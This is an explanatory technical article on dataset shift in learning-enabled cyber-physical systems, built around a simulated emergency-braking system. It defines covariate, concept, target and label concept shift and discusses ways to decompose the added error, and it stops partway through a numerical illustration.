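# Dataset shift in learning-enabled cyber-physical systems: its formal types and why regression components are vulnerable

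## Learned components that output numbers, and the assumption they are trained under

Dataset shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in operation. Formally, the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and true outputs y differs between training and use. A model can pass all its developers' tests and still become inaccurate after a shift, with no fault in its code or hardware. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira published an early statistical treatment of models whose inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training inputs, and proposed weighting the training examples unequally as a remedy. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 volume edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others, brought the scattered research together.

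The consequences become physical when the model belongs to a cyber-physical system, in which software senses and controls a physical process. *Cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, adds that the computational and physical parts together define how such a system behaves. Examples are a car's automatic emergency brake and an insulin pump. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that a cyber-physical system may work effectively on fixed control logic, without learning. Engineers add a learned component, usually a neural network fitted to data, when nobody can write down the rule, such as how to calculate the distance to the car ahead from the pixels of a camera image. The literature calls such a part a "learning-enabled component".

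A classification component picks one label from a fixed list, such as "car", "cyclist" or "pedestrian", and the label is right or wrong. A regression component returns a continuous quantity, such as a distance in metres, a steering angle or a force. This number is almost never exactly right, so developers measure how far off it is. They use a loss function ℓ(f(x), y), which compares the component's output f(x) with the true value y. The simplest loss for classification is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, and its average is the error rate. A common loss for regression is the absolute error |f(x) − y|, whose average, the mean absolute error, has the same units as the output.

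### An emergency brake with two networks

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built an advanced emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their group at Vanderbilt University has continued to use it. The system contains two neural networks. A perception network takes an image from the car's camera and estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. A control network takes that estimate and the car's speed and outputs a braking force. The car slows, the camera takes another image from the new position, and the cycle repeats every 50 milliseconds. The system is a closed loop because the perception network's output affects the images it receives next.

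The perception network learned from images paired with true distances. The control network learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward score. It trained over 1,000 simulated episodes with a reward that favoured stopping between 1 m and 3 m from the obstacle. In one run in light rain, the car started 97.56 m from the obstacle at 96.84 km/h. At that speed it travels about 1.3 m between images. It stopped seven seconds later, 1.98 m from the obstacle.

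In *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) gave the system a new perception network and more data. They trained the network on 15,920 images and kept a further 3,980 as a calibration set, used later to judge how unusual a new image is. The true distances in the training data are nearly uniform between 0 m and 50 m, so any 5 m band holds about a tenth of the images. The simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, and the training images use random values between 0 and 20, so they show only light rain. Rain in this simulator changes only the picture, not the car's braking, so any trouble it causes must come through the camera.

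The network's design comes from *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020). Four convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, feed a few fully connected layers, the last of which has a single unit that outputs the distance. Another branch produces an approximate copy of the input image, which is useful for detection. Training ran for 250 passes through the data, then 100 more with smaller adjustments.

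After training, this version's mean absolute error was 0.04 m on the training images and 0.06 m in testing, both small next to a stopping window 2 m wide. The original perception network, which had 8,160 training images and started its approaches about 100 m out, had larger errors of 0.54 m and 0.56 m. The 2021 paper does not report how many images were in the test set or how the developers chose them.

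The group's accounts of the calibration images also differ. In 2021 Cai and colleagues wrote that they collected them in additional simulations with the same settings. In *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) described a single pool of 19,900 images that they divided at random. The difference matters because a random division can put neighbouring frames from one approach, which look almost alike, into different sets.

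### From test error to error in use

Training is a search for network weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. With n examples, the quantity to minimise is

(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

The goal is a low expected loss in use, E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows the distribution that the component encounters on the road. A low loss on the labelled images is not useful in itself, because their true distances are already known. No one can compute the expected loss directly, because the road distribution is unknown.

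Learned components are trained under the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution, whether in training, testing or use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often take this for granted, and that it is also called the "closed-world assumption".

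If the assumption holds, a developer can hold m examples out of training and average the loss on them to get an unbiased estimate of the expected loss in use. The standard error of this estimate is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss across examples. Suppose the braking network's absolute errors had a standard deviation of 0.06 m and the test set held 1,000 independent images. The standard error would be about 0.002 m, and the developers could quote their test error of 0.06 m with some confidence. The training error of 0.04 m is not an unbiased estimate, because training chose the weights to fit those images.

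The assumption can fail in more than one way. If the test images are not independent, for example because many are near-copies of one another, 1,000 images hold the information of far fewer, and the true uncertainty is larger than σ/√m. If the distribution in use differs from the test distribution, the held-out average converges to the wrong value, and more test images from the old distribution only make the developers more confident in it. Cai and Koutsoukos warn that the error rate estimated at design time may differ from the true one for this reason. The error estimate matters in their own design because they used the perception network's measured error to choose the 1 m minimum stopping distance. In heavy rain, the later network's error can exceed 15 m.

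Even with perfectly i.i.d. data, the developer learns only the average error across images. A mean absolute error of 0.06 m is compatible with an error of 6 m on one image in two hundred if the others average 0.03 m. This is a serious limitation for a braking system, and reporting only the mean does not address it.

Some methods for checking a component in operation assume only that the examples are exchangeable, which is weaker than assuming they are i.i.d. Examples z₁, …, z_N, where each z is a pair (x, y), are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the converse is false. For example, if a simulator picks one rain level at random and then generates a hundred separate scenes at that level, the images are not independent, because a rainy first image makes a rainy second image more likely. They are still exchangeable,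 because every ordering of them is equally likely.

Exchangeability is enough for statements about rank. If a new image is exchangeable with the 3,980 calibration images, and there are no ties, the chance that it scores as the strangest of them all is 1 in 3,981, whatever the distribution. The frames of a single approach are not exchangeable, because the distance to the obstacle falls from each frame to the next, and in reverse order they would show the car backing away. A braking system therefore violates both exchangeability and the stronger i.i.d. assumption even on an ordinary run with no dataset shift.

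### A shifted population and a strange image

People often use "dataset shift" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably, and Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that out-of-distribution data has no generally agreed precise definition. Cai and colleagues (2022) draw a workable distinction. Dataset shift is a population-level difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution in use, and the literature sorts it into four types by which part of P(x, y) changes. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those that the training distribution produces.

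The population of images can shift even when no single image is unusual. A car that brakes at a constant rate from 50 m away and stops at the obstacle spends √(5/50), or about 32%, of its frames within the final 5 m, because the time it needs for the last stretch grows with the square root of that stretch's length. About 10% of the braking network's training images come from that range. Each frame could have come from the training set, so a detector that checks frames one at a time would find nothing unusual. But the mix of distances is different, and if the network is more or less accurate at close range than elsewhere, its average error in use will differ from its average test error.

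An input can also look unusual when the distribution has not shifted. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's runs, with rain inside the training range, a speed-limit sign came into view that their detection network could not reconstruct accurately. The detector rated those frames as unusual until the car had passed the sign. The population had not changed, but the finite training set had left something out. Cai and Koutsoukos list three explanations for an input that looks anomalous, which cannot be distinguished from a single frame: it may be a rare example from the training distribution, it may come from another distribution, or the training data may not have been i.i.d.

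Sinha and colleagues connect distribution shift and a model's domain of competence to different questions. Distribution shift suits questions about a population, such as a model's expected loss after conditions change. Whether to trust a particular output depends on the model's domain of competence, and a model can be incompetent on a rare input even when the training and test distributions are identical. A safety engineer deciding whether to accept a braking system for a fleet needs population statistics, but braking 20 m from a stationary lorry depends on a single output.

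### The operational design domain

Engineers and regulators usually describe the intended use of a vehicle as an operational design domain, not as a probability distribution. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the industry standard SAE J3016, which defines this domain as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These include weather, geography, time of day and the kind of road. The system's maker must show that it is safe within these conditions.

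The concept now has regulatory force. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring its performance on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft rules, a manufacturer was to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

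A car can be within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers said it could operate in, and still encounter something its perception component has not learned to recognize. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never learn that sign if only a handful of training images contain it. The model may also fail to learn a sign in the domain because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score.

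The same could happen to the braking system. If its makers declared it fit for rain of any strength, a cloudburst would be within the domain but well outside the training range of 0 to 20. A list of permitted conditions also does not usually state how often each one occurs, so the distribution of a car's camera images can change completely when the car moves from a dry region to a wet one, or from motorways to city queues, without leaving its domain. Under University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems, developers who cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the conditions they have defined can add restrictions. The braking system's training data would limit its domain to light rain and obstacles no more than 50 m away.

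## Deciding which type of shift a component faces

The term "dataset shift" covers a cloudburst, a change in traffic and a new model of lorry alike, and an engineer who must judge a component has to be more specific. The usual method is to split the joint distribution P(x, y) into two factors and work out which factor changed. Probability theory allows two splits:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x|y)

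For the braking system's perception network, x is a camera image and y is the true distance to the obstacle. P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each distance is for a given image. P(y) is how often each distance occurs, and P(x|y) is how likely each image is at a given distance. The four types of dataset shift are the four ways that exactly one factor of a split can change.

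In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (or covariates), P(x), changes, while P(y|x) stays the same. Heavy rain is the standard example for the braking system. The camera produces streaked, grey images that are missing from the training set, but the rain does not change where the obstacle is.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same. A pure case is hard to find in a camera system, because most things that change the relation between image and distance also change the images. Redefining distance would produce one. Suppose the training distances are measured from the camera, but a later control network uses distances from the front bumper, 2 m further forward. The images stay the same, but every correct distance is 2 m smaller.

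In target shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Cai and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the distances in their training set were nearly uniform, but distances in real traffic may not be. In a city queue, for example, most obstacles are close, but a car 8 m ahead looks the same as it did in training.

In label concept shift, P(x|y) changes and P(y) stays the same. Cai and colleagues tested this by doubling the size of the vehicle ahead. The car still meets it at the usual distances, but the image at each distance is different. At the start of the run, the network's distance estimates were much too small because the larger vehicle covers more pixels.

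Both factors of a split can also change together. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, put these cases in a class of "other" shifts. They thought such shifts were rarer than the other types and wrote that "we currently consider them impossible to solve".

### Conflicting definitions

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists eight names for target shift, including "label shift", "prior probability shift" and "global drift". The problem is worse for "covariate shift". Most researchers require P(y|x) to stay fixed, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that used the term for a change in P(y|x).

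Their own article contains a slip of this kind. Its formal definition of prior probability shift keeps P(x|y) fixed, as target shift requires, but the list in its conclusion keeps P(y|x) fixed instead. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift the same way as that list. P(x) and P(y|x) together determine P(y), so if P(y) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed, P(x) must have changed. "Label shift" in this sense is therefore a covariate shift that also changes the distribution of outputs.

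The two papers on the braking system differ over label concept shift. In 2021 Cai and colleagues listed covariate shift, target shift and label concept shift as the three types. They described concept shift, in which P(x) stays fixed and P(y|x) changes, only as a step toward defining label concept shift. They wrote that in label concept shift the distribution of the output stays the same, rather than that of the input. Their only formula for it was P_train(y) = P_test(y), which also holds when nothing has shifted. They did not specify which conditional distribution changes, though their wording suggests P(y|x).

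In 2022 Cai and colleagues listed concept shift separately, which makes four types, and defined label concept shift as a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays fixed. This definition is better than the earlier one and broader than its likely reading. If P(y) is fixed and P(y|x) changes, P(x|y) must change too, since otherwise the joint distribution would stay the same. But P(x|y) can change without any change in P(y|x), as it does in heavy rain. In their new example, from machine maintenance, a model learns to identify gearbox damage from sensor readings under one load, and then the gearbox runs under a higher load. The kinds of damage are the same, but each now produces different readings.

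### Why one shift can have two names

The four types overlap, because Bayes' rule ties the two splits together:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x)

Suppose each image fits only one distance, g(x). Then P(x|y) is zero unless y = g(x), so all the probability in P(y|x) sits on g(x), however common or rare that distance is. A change in traffic alters P(y) and leaves P(y|x) alone. It also alters P(x), because images of the distances that have become common become more common in the same proportion:

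P_use(x) / P_train(x) = P_use(g(x)) / P_train(g(x))

The target shift is therefore also a covariate shift. In familiar conditions, the braking network's input image almost determines the distance. The network's test error could not be as low as 0.06 m if typical images were compatible with widely different distances.

Target shift and covariate shift differ when images are ambiguous. Suppose spray on the lens blurs the picture, and obstacles are always at either 20 m or 40 m. An obstacle at 20 m looks near in 90% of images and far in the rest, and an obstacle at 40 m looks far in 90% and near in the rest. If the two distances are equally common in training, an obstacle that looks far is at 20 m with probability 0.10. If 80% of obstacles are at 20 m after deployment, that probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. P(y|x) has changed even though the camera, the spray and the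 vehicles are the same, so this target shift is not a covariate shift.

An example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues lies between these extremes. They drew inputs for two classes from bell curves centred on −2 and 2, and raised the share of one class from 50% to 70%. This is a clear target shift, but it is also very nearly a covariate shift. The curves barely overlap, so P(y|x) changes noticeably only for inputs near 0, where there are very few examples.

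Heavy rain also fits two definitions. If the distribution of distances, P(y), stays the same while P(x) changes, P(x|y) must have changed, because P(y) and P(x|y) together determine P(x). Any covariate shift that leaves P(y) unchanged is therefore also a label concept shift under the 2022 definition.

The double-size vehicle fits only one of the named types, label concept shift. A vehicle's width in the image is proportional to its real width divided by its distance, so a double-size vehicle at 40 m looks as wide as a normal one at 20 m. If the network goes by apparent size, an image that corresponded to 20 m in training now corresponds to 40 m, so P(y|x) has changed. P(x) has changed too, because double-size vehicles spread evenly between 0 m and 50 m look like normal vehicles spread evenly between 0 m and 25 m. Images that look nearer than 25 m become twice as common, and those that look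 farther disappear. Since both factors of P(x) · P(y|x) have changed, that split puts the shift in the "other" class. It counts as label concept shift under the split P(y) · P(x|y), where only P(x|y) has changed.

This calculation assumes that apparent size is the only cue. A real image contains others, such as how high in the image the wheels meet the road, and a network that used them could detect that something was wrong. The underestimates in the 2021 test suggest that the braking network relied heavily on size.

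### Which variable is the cause

The double-size vehicle looks simple in one split and complicated in the other because of the direction of cause and effect, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues use to sort problems. In an X→Y problem, the input causes the output. Their example is credit card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem, the output causes the input, as in medical diagnosis, where a disease causes the symptoms.

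The perception network faces a Y→X problem: the distance to the obstacle helps cause the image, and the network infers the distance from the image. Traffic and the car's own braking determine P(y), while optics, weather and the appearance of vehicles determine P(x|y). These two factors can change independently, so a single physical change often alters only one of them. P(x) and P(y|x) each depend on both factors, so a change in either factor can alter both P(x) and P(y|x).

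Other components of the same car face X→Y problems. One might predict the car's stopping distance from its speed and the braking force. Driving faster changes P(x) but not the physics, so this is a covariate shift. Worn brake pads lengthen the stopping distance at a given speed and force, which is a concept shift. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar case in which a delivery drone's motors slowly degrade until a learned model of its motion becomes dangerously inaccurate.

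The causal direction between input and output depends on what a component is designed to predict. In *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems*, a lecture for a course on safe autonomy, Weimer (2019) gave the example of a medical detector that uses the disagreement between two heart-rate monitors to infer whether a patient is moving. Movement disturbs one of the monitors, so the output causes the input. He then asked his students what would happen if they wanted to monitor the doctor's response to alarms. The alarm causes the doctor's response, so here the input would cause the output.

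In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey explained why the causal direction matters. If nothing changes, a model of P(y|x) can work well whichever variable is the cause. But if the input is not the cause and something in the causal process changes, P(y|x) generally changes too, and the relation the model learned is no longer valid. Good performance before a shift is therefore not evidence that a model will perform well after it.

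Moreno-Torres et al. include causal direction in their definitions. They allow covariate shift only in X→Y problems and prior probability shift only in Y→X problems. Their "concept shift" means a change in P(y|x) in X→Y problems and a change in P(x|y) in Y→X problems, and Cai et al. would call the latter label concept shift. Applied strictly, these rules make heavy rain in front of a camera a concept shift. Few roboticists follow them. Sinha et al. and Hodge et al. both use a vision model trained on daytime data and run at night as their example of covariate shift. It is more practical to define the types by which factor changes and to state the causal direction separately.

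### Variables that nobody recorded

P(y|x) can also change when every physical relation stays the same, because the component does not receive everything that matters. Let s be the size of the vehicle ahead. The relation that the network learns is an average over sizes:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, s) · P(s|x), summed over s

Suppose 2% of the vehicles in training are double-size, apparent size is the only cue, and distances are uniform from 0 m to 50 m. An image could show either a normal vehicle at 20 m or a double-size one at 40 m. A double-size vehicle looks half as far away as it is, so its apparent distances span only 0 m to 25 m, and it is twice as likely as a normal vehicle to produce this image. The probability that the true distance is 40 m is therefore (2 × 0.02) / (2 × 0.02 + 0.98), about 4%. If the car moves to a port where 30% of vehicles are double-size, the probability rises to 46%.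 Only the share of double-size vehicles has changed, while the camera and the distance at which each kind of vehicle produces this image are the same.

Storkey calls this mixture component shift. The data come from several sources whose proportions change, and nobody records which source each example came from. If the network also received the vehicle's size s as an input, P(y|x, s) would stay fixed and the move to the port would be a covariate shift. The type of shift therefore depends partly on which inputs the designers choose.

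Rain is different because it is visible in the image. When the image reveals the weather, P(y|x) already accounts for it, so a change in how often it rains cannot alter P(y|x). In 2021, Cai and colleagues gave another reason for treating darkness as a covariate shift, that braking distance should not depend on the time of day. This supports the claim that P(y) stays fixed, but not that P(y|x) does, which also requires that the image reveal the lighting or that each image fit only one distance.

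Target shift is less sensitive than covariate shift to the choice of inputs. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that target shift persists when designers discard or compress some inputs, and calls this property robustness. If P(x|y) is the same in training and use, then anything computed from x, such as a cropped or shrunken image, also has the same distribution at each distance. Covariate shift has no such guarantee. In the port example, it fails when the component lacks the vehicle's size.

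Storkey's chapter sorts shifts into six kinds by how they arise. Two correspond to covariate shift and target shift. A third, source component shift, includes mixture component shift. A fourth, domain shift, is a change in how the system measures its input. For example, a replacement lens with twice the magnification would make a normal vehicle at 40 m look like one at 20 m, which would change P(y|x) in the same way as doubling the vehicle's size.

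The remaining two kinds concern how developers assembled the training set. In sample selection bias, the chance that an example enters the set depends on its true output. In imbalanced data, developers discard common examples to give rare ones more weight. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat selection bias as a cause of shift rather than a type, and they show which type to expect. Suppose the developers discard every image for which their radar failed to measure a distance. If the radar fails mainly at long range, selection depends only on y, causing a target shift. If it fails mainly in visibly wet scenes, selection depends only on x, causing a covariate shift. If selection depends on both, any type of shift can result.

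### Familiar cases in new proportions, and support gaps

The definitions cover both a change in how often familiar cases occur and the arrival of cases with no training data. When a car brakes steadily from 50 m, images from the final 5 m are familiar to the network but make up 32% of the frames in use, compared with 10% in training. Weighting the training images by P_use(y) / P_train(y), which is about 3.2 in this band, makes the training mix match the mix in use. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes many methods that use such ratios.

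For their 2021 test of target shift, Cai and colleagues removed every image between 15 m and 45 m from the training set and then ran the car through the whole range from 50 m to 0 m. In the missing band P_train(y) is zero, and no weight can turn zero images into some. This is a support gap, a region of inputs or outputs met in use that has no training data. (The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of values that it can produce.)

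Both cases satisfy the definition of target shift. Cai and colleagues introduced target shift with the example of unusual traffic patterns, which often only change the proportions of familiar distances, but their experiment tested a gap in the training data. Their rain test has a gap too, with rain settings from 0 to 20 in training and from 30 to 100 in testing. The double-size vehicle never appears in training either. The three experiments test missing data, but none isolates the effect of a change in proportions.

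A support gap also weakens the definitions of shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a training distribution determines P(y|x) only for inputs that have some probability under it. For an image that training could never produce, P_train(y|x) can take any value, so comparing it with P_use(y|x) is meaningless. The usual measure of concept shift averages such differences over the inputs met in use, so it can take arbitrary values.

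Heavy rain is a covariate shift only if P(y|x) is the same in training and use. If training contained no heavy rain, the training data cannot confirm or refute this. The claim then rests on the physical knowledge that rain does not move obstacles, and engineers should record it as an assumption.

Chen and Xia address this by pairing inputs from use with training inputs, mostly ones close by. They find the pairs with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, and add a term that makes the pairing unique. They then measure the distance between the two output distributions in each pair and average the distances. This average is well defined even where the supports differ, because every pair contains a real training input.

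The measured concept shift combines any change in the relation between image and distance with the gap to the nearest training data, so a positive value does not show that the relation has changed. When the training data lacks the band from 15 m to 45 m, the method can pair an image taken at 30 m only with training images taken at least 15 m nearer or farther. The measured concept shift is then positive even though the camera and the vehicles are the same as in training.

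Images pose a further difficulty because no two frames match in every pixel, so almost every new frame is literally outside the training set. Engineers therefore have to look for gaps in conditions they can name, such as rain, lighting, distance and type of vehicle. They should also check combinations of these conditions, because a training set may include night scenes and lorries but no lorries at night.

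### Questions that assign a type

An engineer can assign a type by answering six questions in order.

1. Does the input cause the output, or the output the input? Knowledge of the system is enough to answer this.
2. Do any conditions in use, alone or in combination, lack training data? Records of weather, lighting and vehicle types reveal many gaps without true outputs. To find a gap in the distances themselves, the engineer needs true distances. Cases in a gap need separate treatment, and the remaining questions apply to the rest.
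3. Has P(x) changed? The engineer can compare images from training and use without knowing any distances.
4. Has P(y) changed? This needs true outputs.
5. At the same true distance, do the images differ from those in training? This is a comparison of P(x|y), and it needs true outputs.
6. For the same kind of image, do the true distances differ from those in training? This is a comparison of P(y|x), and it needs true outputs as well.

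Questions 4 and 5 cover P(y) and P(x|y). If only P(y) has changed, the component faces target shift, and if only P(x|y) has changed, it faces label concept shift. Questions 3 and 6 cover P(x) and P(y|x). A change in P(x) alone is covariate shift, and a change in P(y|x) alone is concept shift. If both answers in a pair are yes, the shift has no simple name under that pair, though it may have one under the other.

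Some shifts will get two names, one from each pair of questions. Questions 4 and 5 usually better describe what changed in the world for a Y→X component such as the perception network, and questions 3 and 6 usually do so for an X→Y component. Question 6 is important in either case, because a network that estimates y from x depends on P(y|x) staying the same as in training.

Without true outputs, the engineer can answer only the first three questions, and those answers may not identify the type of shift. Suppose the car's images now show more vehicles that look near. Normal-size vehicles between 0 m and 25 m would produce this pattern, and so would double-size vehicles between 0 m and 50 m. If apparent size is the only cue, the two sets of images are identical. The first case is a target shift, in which the network remains correct, while the second is a label concept shift, in which it outputs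 half the true distance.

*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that it can be impossible to know in advance whether covariate shift or target shift has occurred, and that estimates based on the two assumptions tend to differ noticeably. The paper recommends assuming target shift if the class causes the features. For the braking network, that assumption would be right for a traffic queue but wrong for a row of lorries. Weimer adds that inferring a change in P(y) from inputs alone requires the further assumption that P(y) changes exactly when P(x) does. A pure concept shift in an X→Y problem cannot be detected from the inputs.

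A few true outputs from the new setting can resolve much of this uncertainty, and Storkey argues that they are very valuable. A braking system can obtain them after the event if the obstacle is stationary. Once the car has stopped, someone measures the remaining gap and adds the distance travelled since each earlier frame, calculated from the recorded wheel rotation, to get the true distance at that frame. If the network reported 20 m when the car was 40 m from the obstacle, closer traffic alone cannot explain why the images look near.

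## Working out how much error each type adds

Knowing the type of a shift is not enough to work out how much error it will add. A large change in the data can be harmless if the model makes little use of the variable that changed, or if the performance measure is insensitive to the change (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*). A shift increases overall error when it makes inputs with large errors more common, or when it makes errors larger on the same inputs.

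### Splitting the rise in average loss

The conditional risk, R(x), is the component's average loss at a given input x. For the braking system's perception network, it is the average error in metres over all the occasions when the camera delivers image x. The network's output for that image is fixed once training ends, so R(x) can change only if P(y|x) changes. The average loss is the conditional risk averaged over the inputs:

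average loss = Σ P(x) · R(x), summed over x

It can therefore rise because P(x) has changed, because R(x) has changed, or both. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the rise as the sum of two parts:

changed inputs: Σ [P_use(x) − P_train(x)] · R_train(x)

changed relation: Σ P_use(x) · [R_use(x) − R_train(x)]

The second part is zero in a pure covariate shift, and the first part is zero in a pure concept shift. The losses for the training setting should come from held-out examples, or the result will mix error from overfitting with error from shift. Feng and colleagues note that economists use a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of 1973, to explain differences in income between groups.

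When both factors change, the size of each part depends on which change the engineer counts first. Consider a hypothetical component that predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed, its braking force and whether the road is wet. In training, 10% of stops are on wet roads, and the average error is 0.1 m on dry roads and 1 m on wet ones. The car then spends a winter on worn tyres, which raise the error on wet roads to 3 m but leave the error on dry roads at 0.1 m. Half of its stops are now on wet roads. The overall average error rises from 0.19 m to 1.55 m, an increase of 1.36 m.

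If the engineer changes the weather first and keeps the original tyres, the average error rises by 0.36 m, and the worn tyres then add 1.00 m. If the engineer changes the tyres first, they add only 0.20 m, because wet roads are still rare, and the weather then adds 1.16 m. Both calculations are correct. Most of the added error comes from the combination of worn tyres and a wet winter, and each calculation attributes that part to whichever change comes second.

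### Comparing losses on shared inputs

The two-part split has another weakness. It needs R_train(x) for every input met in use, and R_train(x) is undefined in a support gap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are common to both settings. (Tiffany Cai, the first author, is not the Feiyang Cai of the braking papers.) They define a shared distribution S(x), which is high where both P_train(x) and P_use(x) are high and zero where either is zero:

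S(x) ∝ P_train(x) · P_use(x) / [P_train(x) + P_use(x)]

The rise in average loss then has three parts:

- Harder familiar inputs: the average of R_train(x) over S(x), minus its average over P_train(x).
- Changed relation: the average of R_use(x) − R_train(x) over S(x).
- New inputs: the average of R_use(x) over P_use(x), minus its average over S(x).

The parts add up exactly to the total rise in error because each starts where the previous one ends. In the winter example, 21% of stops in the shared distribution are on wet roads. Harder familiar inputs add 0.10 m of error, the changed relation adds 0.41 m, and new inputs add 0.85 m.

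| Method | Changed inputs | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, inputs first | 0.36 m | 1.00 m |
| Two parts, relation first | 1.16 m | 0.20 m |
| Three parts, on shared inputs | 0.95 m | 0.41 m |

An engineer who reports such a split should therefore name the method. The shared distribution can be defined in other ways, though Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky found that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice. They also warn that the line between harder familiar inputs and new inputs can be somewhat arbitrary.

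Engineers can't sample the shared distribution directly, so they reweight the examples they have. They train a classifier to predict whether an input came from training or from use. With equal numbers of each, a training example gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from use, and an example from use gets a weight proportional to the probability that it came from training. An image of a cloudburst that could only have come from use gets a weight near zero, so the method attributes its error to new inputs. The weighted averages of the losses then estimate the two averages over S(x). The method requires some true outputs from use, but fewer than retraining would.

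Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky tested the method on shifts they had constructed and so knew in advance. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, leaving out education. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, because education affects employment but was not an input. When they added education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A vehicle's actual size is a similar missing input for a perception network that relies on apparent size.

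In another test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and the method attributed the drop mainly to new inputs. When the training data included all ages but too many young people, it attributed more of the drop to inputs that were familiar but harder. Reweighting old data may be enough in the second case, but the first requires new data.

The method can also replace x with another quantity, such as a weather record or the true output y. Using y suits the perception network because the true distance causes the camera image. R(y) is then the average error at a given true distance, and the method separates the error due to a change in P(y) from the error due to a change in P(x|y). Distances are also easier to compare than camera images, no two of which are alike.

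The method cannot divide the rise in error by type of shift when training and use have no inputs in common. In the braking system's rain test, for example, the rain settings in training and use do not overlap, so S(x) is zero everywhere if every image reveals its setting. The engineer can still measure the total rise in error.

### Subgroups that the average hides

A small rise in the average error can hide a large rise in part of the data. If the error rises by 5 m for 2% of vehicles and stays the same for the rest, the average rises by only 0.1 m. Singh and colleagues built a framework called SHIFT to look for such subgroups. The user first chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable rise in loss. SHIFT then tests whether changed inputs raised the loss by more than the tolerance in any subgroup of at least that size. It separately tests whether a changed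 relation between inputs and outputs did so.

Searching through many subgroups would eventually turn up one that looks bad by chance, so SHIFT divides the data. To look for a changed relation, it fits models of the conditional risk in each setting on one portion and selects the inputs where the predicted rise in risk exceeds the tolerance. It then measures the rise for that group on the remaining data. If the rise is still significant, it runs further tests to check whether a change in a few variables could explain it.

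Singh and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average when they moved the model from an academic hospital to one serving a different population, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The tests pointed to the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals extracted differently from their records. After the researchers corrected this difference, changed inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

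The minimum group size needs to be chosen carefully for a braking system. Singh and colleagues used 5% in their simulations, and at that setting a group of 2% could be tested only as part of a larger group. If SHIFT found a 5% group that contained all the affected vehicles, the average error in that group would rise by 2 m, above a tolerance of 1 m. A group of 0.1% with the same errors would raise the average error of a 5% group by only 0.1 m, which is within the tolerance.

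A negative result is also weak evidence of safety. In one simulation, with 8,000 examples from each setting, SHIFT detected a harmful change in the relation in only 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for the two rival tests. All the experiments measure error by whether labels are right or wrong. The search for subgroups would also work with absolute error, but the test for which variables explain a changed relation assumes a yes-or-no outcome and would need adapting for a regression component.

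### Covariate shift: more of the inputs with large errors

The numbers in this and the next three parts are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose the perception network's average error is 0.06 m in dry weather and 5 m in heavy rain, and heavy rain makes up 1% of cases in testing and 30% in use. The average error in each setting is

testing: 0.99 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.11 m

use: 0.70 × 0.06 + 0.30 × 5 = 1.54 m

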